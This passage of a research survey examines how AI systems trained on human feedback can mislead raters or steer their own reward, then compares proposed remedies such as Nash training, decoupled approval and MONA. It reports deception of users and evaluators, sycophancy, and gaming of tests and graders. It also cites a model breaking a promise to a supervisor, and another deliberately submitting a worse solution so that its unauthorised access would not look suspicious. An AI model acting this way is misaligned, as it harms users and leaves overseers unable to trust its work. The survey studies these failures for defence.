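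- In a third, the user was unsure whether to try something harmful. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead. Those who did so had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly.

In the last case, the simulated user's judgment changed, and training rewarded this because an earlier message improved a later rating. However, Williams and colleagues had designed the simulated users to react this way, and they call the set-up unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, where one might expect more gradual manipulation. Training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with conversations of one or two steps.

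The finding about targeting depends less on how typical the simulated users are. When only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. In the main version, the descriptions hinted that these users were gullible, but other cues also worked. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking.

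Williams and colleagues collected new ratings in every round, as in the online loop where steering is possible. However, their chatbot learned directly from the ratings, with no reward model in between. Lasting changes in a user also could not carry over from one round to the next, because the language models that played the users stayed the same throughout and the conversations began from separately generated situations.

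Something similar has happened with real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

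This is an exploited error in a very widely used product, and it makes the simulated results easier to believe. But it wasn't an experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, and we can't tell from the episode how much the ratings contributed or whether the flattery changed what users later approved of.

Ratings from real conversations support the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that risk distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave them a thumbs-up more often than they did conversations in general. The paper warns that training a preference model on such ratings could create bad incentives. This is only a correlation, and people who have such conversations may also rate more generously.

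### More convincing but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with RLHF on two tasks, answering questions about long stories and writing programs. People then judged whether the models' outputs were correct. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. For the programs, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests.

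After RLHF, approval rose but correctness hardly did. The last two columns show how often people accepted an output that was wrong.

| Task | Reward during training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about stories | Reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about stories | Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
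| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more plausible evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models' errors fooled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

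The models learned to exploit a fixed reward, and the same tricks then worked on human evaluators who had given no feedback during training. The evaluators came to believe false things about particular answers, but the study didn't test whether their standards changed, and no reward model was trained on their verdicts.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the code. The reward models had scored answers about the stories without seeing the stories. The policy had seen only the opening of each story, which was too short to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. Training could therefore reward how plausible an answer sounded but hardly whether it was correct. About a third of the programming problems were also cut off, and a tight length limit may itself have encouraged dense, unreadable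 code.

They then repeated the training in one of the three settings, which used Chatbot Arena votes. This time they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer base model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had not improved it.

Chandna and colleagues in turn claim slightly too much when they attribute the original result for this setting entirely to the missing text. When they put the shortened stories back and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not reappear. Something else they changed must therefore also have mattered. They did not repeat the human part of the study, so Wen and colleagues' measurements of the evaluators' mistakes still stand.

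Carroll, who also co-led the experiment with simulated users, accepts in the critique that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. But the critique undermines the claim that an ordinary RLHF pipeline is enough by itself to make a model mislead people. The percentages in the table are best read as showing what can happen when a reward model cannot check the facts.

### Agreement and changed judgment

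Recent measurements cast doubt on the common argument that sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users and agree with them, proves that models have learned to influence their raters.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They used three benchmarks, which measure whether a model drops correct answers under pressure, echoes users' opinions, or protects users' self-image. In all nine combinations of model family and benchmark, the model's sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of its score just afterward, and at least 85% of its score at the end of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

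The largest later increase in agreement with users came from a final training stage that rewards answers a program can verify, not from preference training. One model, OLMo 3, sided with users' opinions 80% of the time before preference training, 82% after it, and 94% after the final stage. Agreement is therefore a poor sign that a model has been gaming human feedback, since a model can learn to agree without such feedback.

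These models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ. The example answers used before preference training may also include text by chatbots already trained on people's preferences, in which case those preferences would have influenced the models before that stage. Evidence about the first stage, pretraining, also conflicts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an early finding of sycophancy in models that had only been pretrained did not replicate on OpenAI's models.

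The same paper also describes a test of 11 models on moral conflicts told from either side. In 48% of cases, the models affirmed whichever side the user took. This shows that the models' judgments were inconsistent, but it doesn't by itself show anything about the users.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separate the reasons a model might change its answer. They replayed conversations with eleven leading models about 760,000 times, with and without a line in which the user pushes back. On moral questions, the effect depended heavily on what the line said. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was affected more by the mild dispute (22 points) than by the opposite opinion (13 points). Across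 the models, susceptibility to one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other.

When pressured on arithmetic problems, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without reworking the problem. A score that counts every change of answer doesn't distinguish between the two. It also measures only changes in the model's answers, and a model that gives in to a user hasn't necessarily changed the user's mind.

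*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment on how people see their own conflicts with others after using a sycophantic AI or a less sycophantic one. Compared with the less sycophantic version, the sycophantic one raised people's ratings of how right they had been by about 1.1 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 0.5 points. People also rated its answers about 0.4 points higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

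In this experiment, a changed judgment and a higher rating appear together in real people, which none of the training experiments shows. The researchers set the level of sycophancy themselves, so no system learned to produce the effect. The design also doesn't establish how the judgment and the rating are linked. People may rate agreement highly because it is pleasant, whether or not it also persuades them. A reward model trained on these quality ratings would favour sycophantic answers either way. This would amount to steering only if the changed judgment also affected how people rate later answers, which the experiment didn't test.

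### Siding with the grader

A system that steers its reward function has to be sensitive, in some way, to what earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for that sensitivity in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run without safety training.

Ordinary behaviour can't show whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its developers' intentions, because both lead to the same behaviour whenever the two agree. The researchers therefore created disagreements by training two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the two copies then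 wrote different code, the difference showed whose preferences the model followed. The documents had to give the two parties opposing preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes may treat that as what everyone likes.

Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 followed the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whether the grader conflicted with the leadership, users or an invented European law. When the grader wasn't involved, the models' choices between the other parties changed comparatively little.

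Another test examined honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then needed that tool to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it learned anything from the documents, so the belief that the grader wanted the task finished didn't make it less honest. The belief that the grader wanted honesty did change its behaviour, which suggests that its good conduct depended on what it thought would be rewarded.

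Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 in a version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5 the corresponding shifts were 2 and 15 points, so the size of the effect varies a lot between models. When Højmark and colleagues tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, it usually identified the right one. But for a model trained to please users, three of the four tests pointed slightly more to the grader than to users.

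This experiment bears more directly on motive than the others. It shows that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about the grader, without anyone intending it. But the models adapted to the grader's preferences and had no opportunity to change them, and they received no reward during the test. The behaviour fits exploitation better than steering. So does another case that the paper cites from Anthropic's documentation, in which Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

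### Steering a reward function that is then relearned

None of these experiments shows a system using a cycle, a wording effect or an order effect to change a reward function that a learner then refits, though they contain many of the parts. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary used order to change people's responses, but no learner inferred anything from those responses. OpenAI's update used real ratings as a reward, and Williams and colleagues collected new ratings in each round, but neither case documents a reward model shifting because the policy had influenced the people whose feedback trained it. In Wu's choice-blindness experiment, a researcher rather than a trained system tricked people into defending answers they had rejected. None of the studies checked whether the preferences involved formed a cycle.

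Armstrong and colleagues' gridworld agent, which avoids asking its parents about its career, is still the clearest case of a system influencing its own learned goal. But the agent exploits a learning rule that the designers wrote by hand, not an inconsistency in anyone's preferences.

A direct test would take fairly few resources. Researchers could find prompts on which a panel's pairwise choices form a stable cycle, let a policy write both answers in every comparison, and refit the reward model after each round. They would train one policy on the current reward model alone and give another credit for the scores it will receive after the next refit. If the second policy steered the reward model, it would show the panel different kinds of answers than the first policy did, and the highest-scoring answer would then change. The panel would also judge a fixed set of pairs before and after training.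 If those judgments stayed the same while the scores changed, the policy would have altered what the reward model learned without altering the panel's preferences.

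## Proposed remedies and what each costs

A policy can use inconsistent feedback to steer its reward model only if several conditions all hold, so a remedy needs to prevent just one of them. Researchers have proposed changing the learner, the questions, the link between a policy and its feedback, and the goal.

### Training a policy that no alternative beats

A general preference model compares two answers directly instead of scoring each one separately, as a reward model does. It can therefore exactly represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. But without a score for each answer, there is no highest score to train the policy towards.

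Munos and colleagues replace the score with a contest between policies. They look for the policy that does best against its most effective opponent:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a person prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium of this game, and no alternative policy beats it more than half the time.

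The solution for the 70% cycle is to write A, B and C each a third of the time. A policy that always wrote A would lose 70% of comparisons to one that always wrote C. A policy that wrote A half the time, and B and C a quarter each, would still lose to C 55% of the time. Against the even mixture, any answer wins 50% of the time on average, because it wins 70% of comparisons with one kind, 50% with its own kind and 30% with the other.

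During training, the policy writes one answer and an opponent writes another. The reward is the probability, according to the preference model, that the policy's answer beats the opponent's. In one of the algorithms from Munos and colleagues, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting one. They prove that, in a simplified setting, this algorithm converges to the equilibrium of a game that includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

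The main drawback is that the policy answers partly at random, so two people with the same question may get different kinds of answer. The mix of answers also doesn't match the share of people who favour each kind. Suppose 40% of people in the headache example favour brief answers, 30% thorough and 30% cautious. The equilibrium policy then gives brief answers 40% of the time, thorough 20% and cautious 40%. A general preference model can also be slow, because ranking 64 answers takes 2,016 pairwise comparisons, while a reward model needs 64 scores.

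### Newer versions of the game

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) has the players move in turn. A leader writes an answer, then a follower reads it and tries to write one that people would prefer. On an even cycle, the follower replies to A with C, to C with B and to B with A. A user who keeps rejecting answers therefore sees all three kinds within three attempts, whereas three draws from the Nash mixture include the user's favourite only 70% of the time.

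In tests with a half-billion-parameter language model, the leader's answers tied with those of a Nash-trained model, and the follower's beat them 59% of the time. The preference model used in training also judged the answers, so part of the gain may come from exploiting its errors. Pásztor and colleagues also tested an eight-billion-parameter model on a separate benchmark judged by GPT-4. After a correction for length, the starting model won 9% of comparisons, the leader 35% and the follower 45%. But the follower complied with checkable instructions less often than the starting model (62% against 67%), and using it requires generating a second answer for every prompt.

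Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, give each answer both a score $r$ and a direction $v$. The model's log-odds that people prefer A to B are

$$r_A-r_B+v_A^{\top}Wv_B,$$

where the matrix $W$ makes the last term change sign when A and B swap places. In two dimensions, this term depends on the angle between the two directions. If A, B and C lie at equal distances around a circle, the term has the same size for each step of the cycle, and a scale of 0.98 makes every step 70%. The scores handle whatever part of people's preferences is consistent.

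An earlier model used only the directional term, which saves time because the model processes each answer once. Huang and colleagues prove that, however many dimensions that model has, there are some cycles it can't represent together with an answer that beats everything in them. The combined model adds a separate score, so it can rate that answer highly. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the combined model improved on the older ones by 1.23% when built on a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma. Huang and colleagues emphasise its results on ties, but a tie is not a cycle, so these results don't show that the model found cycles in people's preferences.

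We would expect small gains if people's preferences are mostly consistent. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) study a process that repeatedly replaces an answer with another, favouring answers that people prefer to the current one. They prove that when the cyclic part of the preferences is small, this process and Nash training give nearly the same result, which is the ordinary reward-model solution plus a small correction. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Xing analysed, the part that scores can't represent was tiny. Game-based training should therefore help most where a population is sharply divided, a case that ordinary benchmarks don't test.

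### Whether the answer still depends on the questions

Having people compare A and B ten times as often as the other pairs made a Bradley–Terry model rank A first. Munos and colleagues argue that a general preference model "essentially" doesn't depend on the mix of comparisons, because it learns each pair's probability directly. With enough data, it learns the 70% preference in each of the three pairs, however often people compare each one, and the Nash solution remains an even mixture of the three options.

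Adding a duplicate also doesn't change the other options' shares of the mixture. If B has two equivalent wordings, they split B's third, and A and C keep a third each. In the Bradley–Terry fit, adding the same duplicate broke the tie.

A general preference model also removes the incentive created by foresight. In its simplest form, the foresight term in Gauthier and colleagues' analysis rewards answers that people prefer more often than the model predicts. Once the model correctly predicts that people prefer an answer 70% of the time, the bonus for that answer is zero.

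Gölz and colleagues prove a related result for a population in which each user has consistent values. Unlike ordinary RLHF, Nash training guarantees at least a certain fraction of the best achievable average benefit, regardless of how the comparisons are sampled. The fraction shrinks as users choose more decisively, but only in inverse proportion.

These results require data on every pair that matters. Suppose people compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C. A reward model predicts that 84% would choose A over C, when the true figure is 30%. A general preference model doesn't have to make that prediction, but it must extrapolate from similar comparisons and may make the same error. A would then appear to beat both alternatives, and the Nash policy would output only A. A policy that almost never outputs C gives people few chances to compare A with C, and it could still gain from the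 missing data.

A general preference model also does not correct wording effects or flattery. If people prefer a treatment when an answer describes it in terms of lives saved, the model learns that preference accurately and the policy uses the favoured wording. Training a reward model on paraphrases addresses this more directly, but in Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues' experiment it only partly worked and lowered accuracy on unaltered items.

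### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Developers can also try to change the answers the learner receives without changing the learner itself. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught participants the rewards for a vehicle crossing a grid, such as a point lost for each move and 50 gained for reaching the destination. They then asked participants to compare short clips of the vehicle.

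People can sensibly compare such clips in at least two ways. They can add up the points earned in each clip, or they can judge how far each clip's decisions fall short of the best possible ones, a measure called regret. A clip that collects coins while driving away from the destination may earn more points than another clip but have higher regret. A learning algorithm that assumes one rule when people use the other can infer the wrong rewards.

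The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards a chosen rule:

- They displayed each clip's points or regret on the screen. Both displays shifted people's choices clearly towards the matching rule, in groups of about 40. This method requires knowing the true rewards, so it only shows that the effect is possible.
- They taught people to calculate points or regret, with ten people per group. Both lessons worked in the same game. When people then moved to a different game, the points lesson still shifted their choices but the regret lesson did not. Those taught regret reported more trouble concentrating, which the researchers attribute to fatigue.
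- They changed only the question, with nine or ten people per group. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small shift towards points. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no statistically significant effect. In a game with random events, a question meant to encourage a third rule significantly shifted people towards regret instead.

Choices that fit the assumed rule better usually led to better learned rewards, but not always. After the points lesson, people's choices in the original game matched the points rule more closely, yet the reward function learned from them performed worse than one learned from untrained people's choices.

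Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying rewards. That fairly describes their experiments, because participants were applying rewards they had just been taught. The researchers could also check the learned rewards against the true ones. Chatbot answers have no known reward to check against, so a developer can't tell whether a lesson has improved how people report their preferences or changed what they value.

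A person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A must reverse at least one of those choices to become consistent, and the choices don't show which one is mistaken. A lesson that makes the person consistent therefore partly determines which ranking they end up with. If the cycle comes from disagreement within a group, each person is already consistent, and the lesson should leave the cycle in place, because teaching could remove it only by changing somebody's values.

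Teaching a labeler to ignore the order of two answers is easier to defend, since hardly anyone thinks order should matter. Explaining what a question means is also easier to defend. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest treating preference labels as survey measurements, whose results depend partly on the survey's design. Ghafouri and colleagues' checks for inconsistent annotators serve a similar purpose, although nobody has shown that acting on their results improves a reward model.

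Developers could also record how long a person takes to choose. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses this time as a sign of how strong the preference is. In the paper's setting, a model given only choices can't correctly infer every new person's values, and adding response times solves the problem. The proof covers a simple one-layer model, so it doesn't show that choices alone are always insufficient. Response times might help to distinguish a firmly split group from one in which everyone is unsure, but they can't show which preference in a cycle is wrong.

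### Choosing the questions independently of the policy

Collecting all the labels before training prevents the policy from influencing them. But then nobody corrects the reward model's mistakes about behaviour that appears later, as Christiano and colleagues saw in Pong.

A less drastic option is to keep collecting labels but give each type of comparison a fixed weight. In the earlier example with 1,000 comparisons of A with B and 100 of each other pair, counting each A–B comparison as a tenth of a comparison restores the three-way tie. Someone must first decide which texts belong to the same type, which is hard when a language model can reword an answer endlessly. Weighting also can't replace comparisons that nobody made. The counterfactual construction that Armstrong and colleagues propose would go further, but someone must choose its default policy.

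### Separating approval from the action taken

Even with well-chosen questions, a policy may interfere with the answers. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the agent draw two actions independently from its policy. The agent carries out one, asks a supervisor how good the other would be, and is trained only on that answer.

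Suppose an agent can work, which deserves an approval score of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score recorded. If the agent is scored on the action it takes, pressing the button scores 10 and working scores 1, so it learns to press. Now suppose the agent draws the action it is scored on separately from the action it takes, and presses the button half the time. The button then adds an average of 5 to the score, whichever action is being scored. Working scores 6 on average and pressing scores 5, so training favours working.

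The general proof has the same structure. If $k$ is the action in question, $\delta(k)$ its true approval and $c$ the corruption, the average training update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big].$$

The last factor is always zero, so the corruption has no effect on average.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks represents the agent's feedback, so the agent can raise its score by pushing a block.

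| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18–26% | 9.5–13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6–12% | 11.9–13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with feedback the agent can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The ranges cover two learning algorithms. Penalising detected tampering failed because the agent learned to move the blocks in a way the detector missed. Most of the improvement came from switching to approval. Each action is then judged on its own, so the agent gains nothing by creating later chances to tamper. Drawing the second action separately reduced tampering further.

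The proof assumes that corruption affects every verdict equally, but influence over people often affects some verdicts more than others. If pressing the button added 10 only to verdicts about pressing, then pressing would score 5 on average and working would score 1, so the agent would learn to press. Flattery that makes people more tolerant of flattery works this way. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge the general problem of actions that raise approval specifically of those same actions. Under this method, the policy also still determines how often each kind of action is judged.

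It also requires a lot of feedback. The agents trained for about 100 million steps, with a neural network standing in for the supervisor. Real supervisors would have to judge actions that nobody carried out, which is harder than judging visible results.

### Rewarding only the next step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, focus on removing the reward for influence that pays off later. They train the agent on each action's immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, with no credit for rewards that actually arrive later. An agent can still learn long plans, but only when each step looks sensible to the overseer.

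One experiment in the MONA paper closely resembles the case of an agent that influences its own reward function. A language model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote a program and was rewarded when the program passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial. Its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on hidden tests. Training with MONA produced a lower measured reward but better programs.

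In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided from the summary. Nationality determined the correct decision in the artificial data, so using it increased the model's reward. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for some applicants. MONA prevented this, but the model scored lower on the decisions.

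The protection works only if the overseer judges whether a step looks good, not whether it led to a high reward. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model continued from the summary, the hidden signal returned.

MONA reduces performance because an agent won't learn good plans that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because the risks from those systems were limited and developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking. MONA also can't prevent sycophancy within a single answer, since persuading the overseer is rewarded immediately. In standard RLHF for chatbots, each episode is one answer, so training already optimizes only for immediate reward and MONA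 would change little. It matters more for long conversations and for agents that work through many steps.

A real overseer would probably be a learned model, which may be wrong. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested learned overseers in a grid game from the original MONA paper, where an agent can block a camera to score twice. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. The best run with a learned overseer also had no cheating, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to training for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that rarely completes its task has had little chance to discover cheating, so the result is almost no evidence about whether learned overseers are safe.

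### Replacing preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that these repairs preserve a mistaken goal. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences vary with context and over time. They think learning a reward function makes sense only for narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. They argue that a general assistant should instead follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on.

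Under a preference-based goal, Bob's later enthusiasm for conspiracy theories can count in favour of having converted him to them. A standard that forbids manipulation would rule out the conversion however he felt afterwards. A cycle in people's preferences would also become a sign that they haven't worked out how to balance several considerations, rather than a target for the system to match.

But people still have to write the standards, agree on them and judge whether an answer meets them, all of which are subject to the same framing effects and disagreements. A group choosing among draft standards can have cyclic majorities, and whoever sets the order of votes can exploit them. Once the group has agreed, a labeler must decide whether an answer is honest or helpful enough. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research showing that annotators have wide discretion in applying such principles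 and often disagree. If a developer trains a reward model on those judgments, most of the original problem returns.

The proposal still has the advantage that a group can settle a standard in public before training, with time to notice contradictions and discuss reasons. The policy being trained doesn't take part in that discussion or choose its questions. Standards could therefore spare labelers from making the most contested decisions in hurried comparisons, though labelers would still make many smaller judgments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present this as a research agenda and support it with philosophical argument, not experiments.

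### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | What it prevents | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General preference model with Nash training | Changing the result by changing how often people compare each pair, if every pair has enough data | Partly random answers and more computation | Proofs, and tests judged largely by models |
| Teaching labelers or rewording questions | Some misreading of people's choices | Labelers' time and fatigue, and a risk of imposing values | Small human studies with taught rewards |
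| Labels collected before training | All influence on the labels during that run | Mistakes about new behaviour go uncorrected | The Pong experiment shows the cost |
| Fixed weights for each type of comparison | Changing the result by changing how often people compare each pair | Someone must classify the answers, and rare pairs stay uncertain | Follows from the Bradley–Terry fit |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | Gaining from corruption that affects all verdicts equally | Much more feedback, about actions nobody took | A proof and a 3D simulation |
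| Short-horizon training with approval | Gaining from influence that pays off in later steps | Loss of good plans the overseer doesn't understand | Two language-model tasks and a grid game |
| Agreed standards | Using a person's later approval to justify changing them | Negotiation, and continued reliance on human judgment | Philosophical argument |

Some of these remedies conflict with other safety measures. Short-horizon training removes credit for later effects, while Gauthier and colleagues add such credit to help correct a reward model's errors. The safer approach depends on whether the reward model's faults are mostly cycles or mostly errors that honest labels can correct, so developers would need to find out which is more common in their own data.
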